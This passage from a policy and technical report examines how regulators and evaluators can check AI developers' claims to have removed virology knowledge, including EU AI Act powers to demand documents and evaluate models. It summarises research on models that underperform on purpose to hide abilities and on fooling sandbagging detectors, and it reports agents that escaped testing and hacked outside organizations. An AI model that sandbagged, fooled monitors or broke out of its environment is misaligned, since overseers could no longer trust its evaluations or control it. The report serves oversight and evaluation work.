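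The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 16 updates and 128 examples. For every method that left the model usable, at least one such attack reversed more than 30 points of the apparent removal. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. When UK AISI contributed input attacks that most of the team had not seen, that figure fell to 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

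All 65 models were derived from one fairly small model, and all had learned the material before unlearning it. The study therefore shows that testing outputs can miss suppressed knowledge, but not that a model whose training data was properly filtered has any knowledge to find. Che and colleagues also did not retrain a model that had never learned the subject, although 128 examples could hardly have taught it the subject.

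For products whose weights stay private, a developer could use Li and colleagues' defense of unlearning, that the remaining knowledge may do little harm if the best known prompt gets 28% out of a model. But this defense only supports the claim that no known prompt reaches the knowledge, which is a weaker reason to drop safeguards than real removal would be.

### Models that underperform when tested

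A low score is also misleading if the model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to sandbag, and researchers worry that future models might do it to avoid restrictions or retraining. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that it could also happen by accident, if a developer's unlearning teaches the model to fail without removing the capability.

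Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could detect hidden capabilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that underperformed and wrongly flagging all three that did not. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

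Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored both underperforming models to full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a gain did not prove that someone had hidden an ability. This hardly matters for testing a claim that the removal is durable, since the ability is easy to restore either way.

Training the models on tests where they were not underperforming did not stop them from underperforming on others. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging on virology may therefore need to train the model on virology questions, which a fine-tuning service with its safety checks on would probably reject. Training on harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but evaluators cannot rely on it to undo sandbagging.

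The type of training also matters. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back on hazardous-biology questions. They found that some of the models resisted reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, but that fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored the ability.

Output-based checks that take fewer resources have been easy to defeat. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that a text-only check stopped working once they retrained the model against it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the pattern of options a model picks can reveal underperformance, but notes that a sophisticated enough model could imitate a normal pattern.

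These researchers built the underperforming models themselves, so their results are not evidence that any commercial developer has done the same. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

### The virology score before and after retraining

Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 four-option questions to the virology developer's model through its API, and the model gets 260 right. All the figures in this example are invented. A model that guesses has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of

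√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

A score of 26% is less than one standard error above chance, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in four. With a 95% margin of error, the model's underlying score is at most about 28.7%. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, that score shows knowledge of at most 5% of the answers. More questions would narrow the range but would not show whether the model lacks the other answers or has them and fails to give them.

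Suppose an evaluator is initially 70% confident that the model never learned the subject and 30% confident that the knowledge is still in the weights. Both explanations predict a score near chance, so the 26% score should not change the evaluator's confidence in either.

The evaluator then retrains the model briefly on a small set of virology texts. From experience with other models, the evaluator expects a large jump 80% of the time if the knowledge is still there and 5% of the time if it is not. If the score rises to 58%, the probability that the model never learned the subject becomes

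(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.13.

If the score does not jump after retraining, the probability rises from 70% to about 92%. A score that rises to 29% would not count as a jump, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The exact probabilities depend on the invented figures, but the retraining trial changes the evaluator's estimate whether or not the score jumps, while the API score did not change it.

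### Testing without handing over the weights

A fine-tuning interface with the safeguards off would give auditors much of the value of full white-box access. Fine-tuning produced the strongest results in Che and colleagues' experiments, and a developer could run the same training on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call an arrangement "de facto white-box" if it lets auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on custom data in the middle of their three access levels, below full white-box access.

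The evaluator would still have to trust that the servers trained the right model in the way requested. This weakens a flat score as evidence for the claim more than it weakens a jump as evidence against it. If API restrictions meant that hidden knowledge would produce a jump only half the time, a flat score would raise the evaluator's confidence in the claim about the virology model to 82% instead of 92%. A jump to a score of 58% would still be strong evidence against the claim.

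Time is another constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. That leaves little time to try several learning rates and train a comparison model.

Evaluators could also examine the weights at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms there and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation "preferred but currently unfeasible".

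Secure enclaves may offer some of the same protection remotely. An enclave is part of a computer that encrypts its memory and issues a signed record of the software it is running. The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the questions, and neither can see the other's input. This also addresses a weakness of API testing, in which the developer sees the questions and could later train a model on them.

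*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which UK AISI kept its biology questions private and Anthropic kept its weights private. Once the model and questions were in place, the test took less than two hours. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the trial used only GPT-2 and five rows of data. In their own pilot, they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on private questions that included chemical and biological hazards.

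The pilot shows that a company will put a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test. But the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the record of what the enclave was running. They also only asked the model questions, and the enclave used a single chip. A retraining trial on a leading model would need many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work. Even then, the record would cover only the model inside the enclave, not the one serving customers.

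The main objection to giving evaluators the weights is the risk of theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and Tlaie and Farrell include governments among the likely attackers. An evaluator's computers would be one more place to attack, possibly with weaker defenses than the developer's. Lower levels of access carry some risk too. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

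This is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to every evaluator, but a much weaker reason to refuse retraining on the developer's own servers, where the weights never leave the company. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

The virology developer would also struggle to justify refusing access on biosecurity grounds. If the model lacks the knowledge and nobody can easily restore it, stolen weights would give a thief little help with virology, so a developer that fears this misuse doubts its own claim that the removal is durable. It could still fear for its trade secrets or worry about the model's other dangerous abilities.

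## The power to demand documents and answers

The filter code, processing logs and internal test results that show how a developer built its training set are in the developer's own files. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand these files and put written questions to the developer. The answers are still the developer's own account, but a false answer can lead to a fine even if the developer has broken no other rule. The developer therefore has reason to be more careful than it was in its launch announcement.

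### How a request works

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Article 91 also provides for a "structured dialogue" before a request, but the Commission can skip it. Under the implementing regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission also does not have to open formal proceedings before making a request.

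Article 91 lets the European Commission request the documentation that a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission can ask without suspecting a breach, but it must connect its question to one of the developer's duties. For the most capable models, a question about virology filtering should meet that requirement, because their developers must assess and reduce serious risks.

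The Commission must specify the information it is requesting, and it sets the deadline for the developer's answer. Someone with legal authority to represent the company must supply that answer. Lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for anything incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

Only the Commission can send an Article 91 request. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt one by showing that it needs the information for its work. The panel's rules (Springlex, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*) also let it seek access to information the Office has received, with due regard for trade secrets. National authorities can ask for the Article 53 documentation but have no general power under Article 91. Outside evaluators, customers and journalists have no right to request any information.

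Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or answers it badly. The cap is 3% of worldwide turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. Some published accounts give figures that don't match the text of Article 101 published by the European Commission. Christoph puts the cap for failing to answer at 1%, and a Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), mentions fines of up to 7%.

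The word "incomplete" matters for capability-removal claims because a developer could be fined even if everything in its reply is true. Suppose the Commission asks the virology developer to describe the filtering it did at every stage of training. The developer could face a fine if it describes its pre-training filter accurately but leaves out that it later trained the model on unfiltered biology papers.

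The Commission would first have to find out about the omission. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which an engineer could use to report that a filter never ran. The Commission might also see a test result that doesn't fit the answer, such as a virology score that jumps after retraining on encyclopedia text. If the Commission closed proceedings because of a misleading answer, the implementing regulation allows it to reopen them.

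### Whether a "simple request" is binding

Regulation 1/2003, part of EU competition law, gives the European Commission two ways to request information from a company. The company can decline to answer a simple request without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for a false reply. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court. The Commission can fine the company if it doesn't answer.

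Article 91 of the AI Act provides only for a "request", which the developer "shall" answer, rather than these two steps. Article 101 attaches a fine to failing to comply, so on that wording the first request is already binding. To get access to the model, however, the Commission has to adopt a decision.

In practice, the Commission seems to be proceeding more gently. Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the developer then risks a fine for not responding. This resembles the competition procedure more than the wording of Article 91.

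Article 91 requires the request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not of fines for silence. A developer that ignored a request could therefore argue that it had no proper warning. That argument looks weak, since Article 101 explicitly allows fines for failing to respond, but the first requests are only a few months old and courts have had little chance to settle the point. Ignoring a first request would probably only delay the developer's compliance by some weeks.

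The lack of a formal decision may also disadvantage developers. They can normally challenge a binding decision in court, but a developer that thinks an Article 91 request goes too far may have to refuse it, risk a fine and contest the fine afterwards.

### The documentation a developer must already have

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the type and origin of the training data, "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", the number of data points and their main characteristics. The developer must also explain how it obtained and selected the data and how it detected unsuitable sources. The law therefore requires the virology developer to describe its filter, although the Annex lets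 the level of detail vary with the model's size and risk.

For models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, the developer must also document its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and any adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. Changing a finished model's weights to suppress virology knowledge is plainly an adaptation, although Annex XI does not mention unlearning.

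Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license do not have to prepare the Article 53 documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Outsiders can test the weights of these exempt models but may have no official description of the filter to compare with their results.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, adds a document called the Model Report. Signatories with systemic-risk models promise to give the AI Office this report by the time they put the model on the market, so the Commission should have it without requesting it. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer that hasn't signed.

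The Model Report must describe how the developer trained the model and on what data, the risks it found, the safety measures it took and the limits of those measures. The Code lists training-data filtering as an example of a safety measure. A developer that relies on filtering to justify weaker safeguards against biological misuse should therefore have to explain in the Model Report why the filter is good enough, and a general statement that it removed harmful content would not be sufficient.

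Signatories also promise to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which can expose a misleading score. If a model refuses 60% of the questions on a virology test, the chance that five random samples contain no refusal is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A reader of the Model Report would almost certainly see that refusals had affected the result and could ask how the developer had counted them.

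A developer outside the Code has no Model Report but has the same legal duties. According to Christoph's summary of the Commission's guidelines, such developers can expect more requests and will have to provide more detail.

### Whether the filter's details are within reach

Neither Annex XI nor the Code explicitly requires a developer to record everything an outsider would need to assess the virology filter. The Commission can request much of what is missing under the part of Article 91 that covers additional information. The table gives the most natural reading of the texts, which the Commission and the courts have yet to confirm for capability-removal claims.

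| Material | Required in the Annex XI documentation? | Open to an Article 91 request? |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of how the filter worked | Yes | Yes |
| Word list, threshold and unit of removal | Arguably, as part of the filtering method | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance |
| Number of documents removed | No; the Annex asks about the data used | Yes, if the developer has the figure |
| Filter code and processing logs | No | Probably |
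| The full training corpus | No | Doubtful; samples or specific searches are easier to justify |
| Hazardous-biology test scores and how refusals counted | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Yes |
| Results of any retraining trials | Probably, for systemic-risk models | Yes |

Thresholds are the easiest of the unnamed items to justify. In one phase of training, adding a classifier nearly halved the amount of data that O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed. If a developer's description omitted the classifier and its threshold, the Commission would not know which of two quite different filters the developer had used.

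The number of removed documents helps check the rest of the answer. If the developer reports a long word list but says it removed only a few hundred documents from a corpus of billions, either the list did not work or the filter covered only part of the corpus. Article 91 does not make clear whether a developer has to calculate a figure it never recorded. A developer that has also deleted the rejected documents may be unable to calculate it, which is one reason the rules on record-keeping matter.

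The power to demand code is more open to dispute. Article 92, on evaluations, mentions access to source code and Article 91 does not, so a developer could argue that the Commission must use Article 92 to see any code. But the filter is a separate program from the model, and the implementing regulation lists source code alongside documents and "other information" that a developer may submit in proceedings. There is no obvious reason why the Commission could demand a written description of the filter under Article 91 but not its few hundred lines of code.

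Demanding the full corpus could be disproportionate. It may contain trillions of tokens, some of them licensed or containing personal data, and the Commission would need to show that it needed them all. The Commission would do better to ask the developer to search the corpus for a list of protocol names and report the matches. It would still have to trust the developer to run the search honestly, though it could threaten a fine for a false result.

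A well-designed request can also make later checks more effective, because a developer that has committed to a detailed account can't easily change it to fit what an evaluator finds. The Commission could ask the virology developer for the cryptographic fingerprints of the weights it tested and of the weights serving EU customers. These would prove little by themselves, but if an inspector later found a different fingerprint on the servers, the developer would have to explain either an undisclosed change or a false answer. The same approach works for the filter code, the corpus and the saved checkpoints.

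### Which models the power covers

Article 91 applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A model trained only to design proteins would usually fall outside the article, even if it raised greater biological concerns than a chatbot.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives

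6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations,

or about one 440th of the threshold. Commission guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a rough indication that a model is general-purpose at all, so the best-documented filtered models would probably not be subject to Article 91. The large commercial models about which developers make removal claims generally would be.

A developer above the threshold can argue to the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. It could support this argument with a capability-removal claim, but the developer would have to substantiate the claim, rather than the Commission having to disprove it. Removing virology capabilities would rarely be enough, since systemic risk under the Act also includes other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

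The deadline for compliance also depends on when the model was released. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The recent AI Omnibus amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. If the virology developer launched its model in June 2025, the Commission could have difficulty showing before August 2027 that it needed the filter's details to assess compliance. If the developer launched it in September 2025, the duties applied from the first day, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

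This gives developers a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one. Wilson Sonsini advises them to work out which of their models benefit from the transition period and document why. For a removal claim, the Commission would need to know whether the weights in use today were on the market before the cutoff, which is another form of the identity question.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed them in a Euractiv interview on August 26. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, gives a later date of August 29 for her confirmation.

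Accounts of who received which questions also differ. Euractiv reports that some developers of the "most advanced" models received security questions and that more than 30 companies received separate copyright questions. Reuters reports that more than 30 companies received safety and security questions, with questions about transparency and copyright following later. Mätzler's account, in which providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, fits Euractiv's better. Virkkunen told Reuters that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not published a list.

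Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The question about evaluators matters for removal claims because the answer should show whether anyone outside the company could fine-tune the model or only send it prompts, and so whether anyone could independently test whether the removal was durable.

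Training data came up mainly in connection with copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal copyright questions. A list of data sources can help a copyright holder without showing what a hazardous-content filter removed. Officials have disclosed nothing to indicate that the Commission asked for a filter's word lists or thresholds, or for proof of unlearning. Some developers may still have described their filters when answering questions about how they reduce risk.

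The AI Office also has limited capacity to examine the replies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office needs specialists to read a training pipeline closely enough to notice a missing stage, and dozens of companies have been answering at the same time.

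In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

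These may have been among the August requests rather than a later round. In a speech on October 14, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, which closely matches the August description. Either way, a disputed removal claim could plausibly follow the same sequence, in which the developer volunteers a summary, the Office decides it is not detailed enough, and the Office then sends a formal request.

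### Models still in testing

The October cases raised the question of whether the Act applies to unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as given in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition of a provider also depends on placing something on the market. Huxiu's analysis concludes that models intended only for internal research may therefore escape duties such as documentation and safety testing.

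Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took a similar view. In comments to Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he argued that the Act does not cover development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service.

An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but adding that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Virkkunen went further in the Reuters interview, saying the law covers a model's entire lifecycle.

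The Commission has some support for a broad reading. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that a model can count as being on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. This makes a good case for covering a powerful model that a company's staff use every day, but a much weaker one for covering an experimental model that was never supposed to leave a test environment. The official's escape theory has little basis in the wording of the definition.

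The dispute matters less for most removal claims than for claims about future models. Once the virology model is on sale in the EU, the Commission can ask about everything the developer did to train it, including work done long before release. But if a developer announces that its next model will contain no virology knowledge, the Commission may have to wait for the launch before it can compel an answer.

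A developer may also keep an unfiltered version for research, which would give an evaluator a useful comparison in a retraining trial. On the narrow reading, the unfiltered model itself falls outside the Act. But the Commission could still argue that it needs any records the developer has comparing the two models in order to assess the released one.

### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are more explicit about training data than Article 91. Under Article 19, a provider facing an inspection must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labeling rules and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Article 19 does not mention filtering, but an inspector who can demand data support could reasonably ask to see what a filter removed.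 The Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover unreleased models, a gap much like the one in the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister send officials to investigate a company, or order it to hand over materials, after a complaint or when the minister suspects a breach of certain duties. The Commission can send an Article 91 request without either. But the Korean officials can enter the company's premises and inspect its records, while the Commission, under Article 91, has to rely on what the developer sends.

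## The EU's power to evaluate a model directly

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission test a general-purpose AI model instead of relying on what its developer reports. In the virology case, the Commission could use this power to rerun the biology test, try to restore the ability by retraining the model, and check which weights the developer's servers are running. Its power to search the training data is much less certain, because Article 92 provides for access to the model and does not mention the data.

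### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model, but it does not need the Board's approval. Article 92, as published by the European Commission, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate EU-level risks from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel.

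The compliance ground seems to require the Commission to request documents first. After that, it should be easy to meet for a removal claim. Even a complete and honest reply would contain only the developer's own evidence, and if the developer never tried retraining the model, no document could show whether the ability would return. The ground could be met even if the developer had answered every question, because the test under Article 92 is whether the Commission has enough information to assess compliance, and a cooperative developer may not have that information.

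The Commission would find it harder to identify which duty the developer had breached, because a false statement in a launch announcement is probably not a breach of the AI Act in itself. The Commission would have to link the statement to a duty under the Act. This could be the duty to reduce systemic risks, if the developer had relied on the filter to justify weaker safeguards, or the duty to keep accurate technical documentation, if that documentation described a filter that never ran.

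The risk ground requires neither an earlier request nor a suspected breach. Fortune (2026) quotes a European Commission statement that lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the systemic risks of AI. The Commission would also have to apply the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", including foreseeable harm to public health. Nothing in Article 92 requires the Commission to prove a risk before investigating it. The virology developer might argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks the capability, but that is the claim the experts would be investigating.

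Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. This would be a good time to ask how the virology developer counted refusals and whether it has a version of the model that does not refuse.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The rules for choosing them are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which it adopted on July 20, 2026. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

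The Commission must normally publish a call for experts, and it may keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use an EU procurement procedure. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and protect the information they receive.

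These rules could exclude many of the people best able to test a removal claim, because they learned to do so by working with developers. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's cooperation, and Apollo Research tested an Anthropic model before its release. Under the regulation, however, the Commission only has to take such ties into account, so it could appoint someone who had recently worked for a competitor of the virology developer, although the developer would probably complain.

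A developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep information secure. The high standard for objections makes it hard for a developer to delay an evaluation by challenging the experts.

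### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation requires the Commission's decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, along with a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which would prevent a developer from trying to comply by providing an interface too slow to answer thousands of questions.

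Besides APIs and source code, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, "internal access", and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may also include every level of access the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not set that as the upper limit. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

Employee-level access matters because developers often have versions of a model that customers never see. If the virology developer's staff can use a version without refusal training or content filters, the experts could ask for it too. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". That duty would plausibly cover an automatic block on virology questions or a fine-tuning service that rejects virology papers.

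Access to the hosting infrastructure would let the experts test the identity claim by fingerprinting the weights on the servers that answer customers. A match would be good evidence only for that day, since the developer could install different weights the next day. Another provision of the regulation lets the Commission set the method and duration for sharing "real or near real-time information" through APIs. The Commission might use it to have the servers send fingerprints of their weights for several months. But that provision governs how a developer sends information, so the Commission would need a separate legal basis for demanding it.

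The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With the logs on, the virology developer could read the experts' questions and train its next model to fail them. It might also identify the experts' account and connect it to a different model.

If the logs are switched off, the developer's security staff might not notice an intruder who took over the experts' account and began copying the weights. The words "to the extent necessary" could allow a compromise in which the developer monitors how much data leaves its servers but keeps no record of questions and answers. The Commission would still have to trust that the developer had turned the other logs off, since the developer runs the machines.

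### Whether experts may retrain the weights

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions retraining, so the virology developer could argue that the experts have no right to do it. The Act allows an evaluation of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a copy trained on thousands of virology papers is arguably a different model, one the developer never sold. Changing the "system state" during use most naturally means altering temporary values, such as activations, not rewriting the weights. The developer could add that Article 92 does not mention weights and that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself powers the Act does not grant.

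The Commission could reply that the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is deliberately open, and that access to weights is an obvious example. Developers' employees routinely fine-tune models, so employee-level access should allow experts to do the same. A ban on retraining would also impede any evaluation of whether an ability can be restored. Because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, the Commission can look beyond the model's current behavior. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service can foresee that customers will train the model further.

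The Commission has the stronger argument, at least for retraining on the developer's own servers. Its position is weaker if the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, because restoring the ability would then require stealing the weights. Even so, theft is foreseeable enough that the AI Office asked developers about it in its first round of questions.

Both texts give less support for a right to take away a copy of the weights. Access doesn't necessarily include transfer, and Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. If the developer offers to let the experts run the same training on the developer's machines, the Commission would struggle to show that it needed a copy. It could instead use the conditions of its decision to require that the experts have an isolated set of machines, that they can freely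 choose the training text and learning rates, and that the retrained copies are deleted afterwards.

Cost could also cause a dispute. Testing a leading commercial model would require many more chips than the two O'Brien and colleagues used, and a careful tester would repeat the trial at several learning rates. The regulation allows minimum technical requirements for the evaluation but does not specify who pays for the computing.

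### Whether access includes the training data

A developer that receives a document request searches its own training data and reports what it finds. If Article 92 covered the data, the experts could search it themselves. They could follow up on unexpected results, read the documents around a match, and look for virology protocols in languages the developer's word list missed. They could also repeat short stretches of the training run, as Choi and colleagues propose.

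The Commission's argument would begin with the access list, which is not exhaustive. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and some employees can open the training data. The regulation also entitles it to access "all the elements" of the model that it needs for the evaluation. Inspecting the filtered data is the most direct way to check whether the developer documented its filtering accurately.

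The AI Office is already considering this kind of access for a different purpose. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated November 27, 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work with a developer over an extended period and have access similar to an employee's. Training data is one example of what they might see, but the AI Office poses this as a question for discussion and does not claim that the law already allows it.

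The developer would rely mainly on the word "model". The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as something trained with a large amount of data, which suggests the data is not part of the model. On this reading, the reference to employees covers only their access to the model, not everything else they can open at work. The "elements" of a model would be its weights and code.

Article 74 of the Act also supports the developer. It gives national market surveillance authorities access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, which include some software used in hiring and education. The legislators therefore knew how to grant access to training data, but they did not mention it in Article 92. The Commission also left training data out of its implementing regulation, though it listed weights and hosting infrastructure.

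The developer's reading seems stronger for the training data as a whole. The filter is a closer case because it is source code, which Article 92 mentions. The developer could insist that Article 92 means only the code that runs the model, but the Commission could reasonably answer that the code that prepared the training data is among the "technical means and tools" needed to evaluate the model.

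| What the experts want to do | Best basis in the texts | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the biology test without refusals or filters | API access; employee-level access | The developer may have no such version |
| Retrain the model on the developer's servers | Weights; employee-level access; no constraints that impede the evaluation | Neither text mentions retraining |
| Take away a copy of the weights | Weights | Access may not mean transfer |
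| Fingerprint the weights serving customers | Hosting infrastructure | The result holds only for that moment |
| Read the filter code and run it on sample documents | Source code; employee-level access | The filter is separate from the model |
| Search the training data or repeat part of the training | Employee-level access; "all the elements" of the model | Both texts provide for access to the "model" and do not mention the data |

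No known Commission decision or court judgment has settled the questions about retraining, the filter or the training data. Until one does, the Commission would be wise to accompany any access decision with an Article 91 request for the filter code and for specific searches of the data. It would then still have the developer's answers to that request if a court later ruled that Article 92 did not cover the data.

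### Industry objections and the final text

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on March 12, 2026, and accepted comments until April 9. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the business association AI & Partners objected on the first day to the clause on employee-level access. The association called it "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" and wanted the text to refer to access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation's objectives.

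The objection has some force. A company that lets hundreds of engineers handle its weights would have to give the experts more access than one that restricts them to a small team. This penalizes openness within a company and might encourage developers to tighten internal access before an evaluation. But a fixed list would go out of date quickly, and developers could design their systems around it.

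AI & Partners also complained that a developer could not contest the terms of access before having to comply, citing the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under general EU law, a developer can ask the EU courts to annul an access decision, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision. Annulment offers limited protection after access has taken place, because the experts would still know what they had seen.

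The closest the Commission has come to an answer is the final text, which kept employee-level access and made clear that the Commission could ask for more. It also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to the wording the association wanted but leaves out "necessary". The draft would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final version only mentions disabling them. The Commission also raised the minimum time developers have to respond to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21. It did not add a procedure for contesting access in advance, though a developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires.

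### What can follow an evaluation

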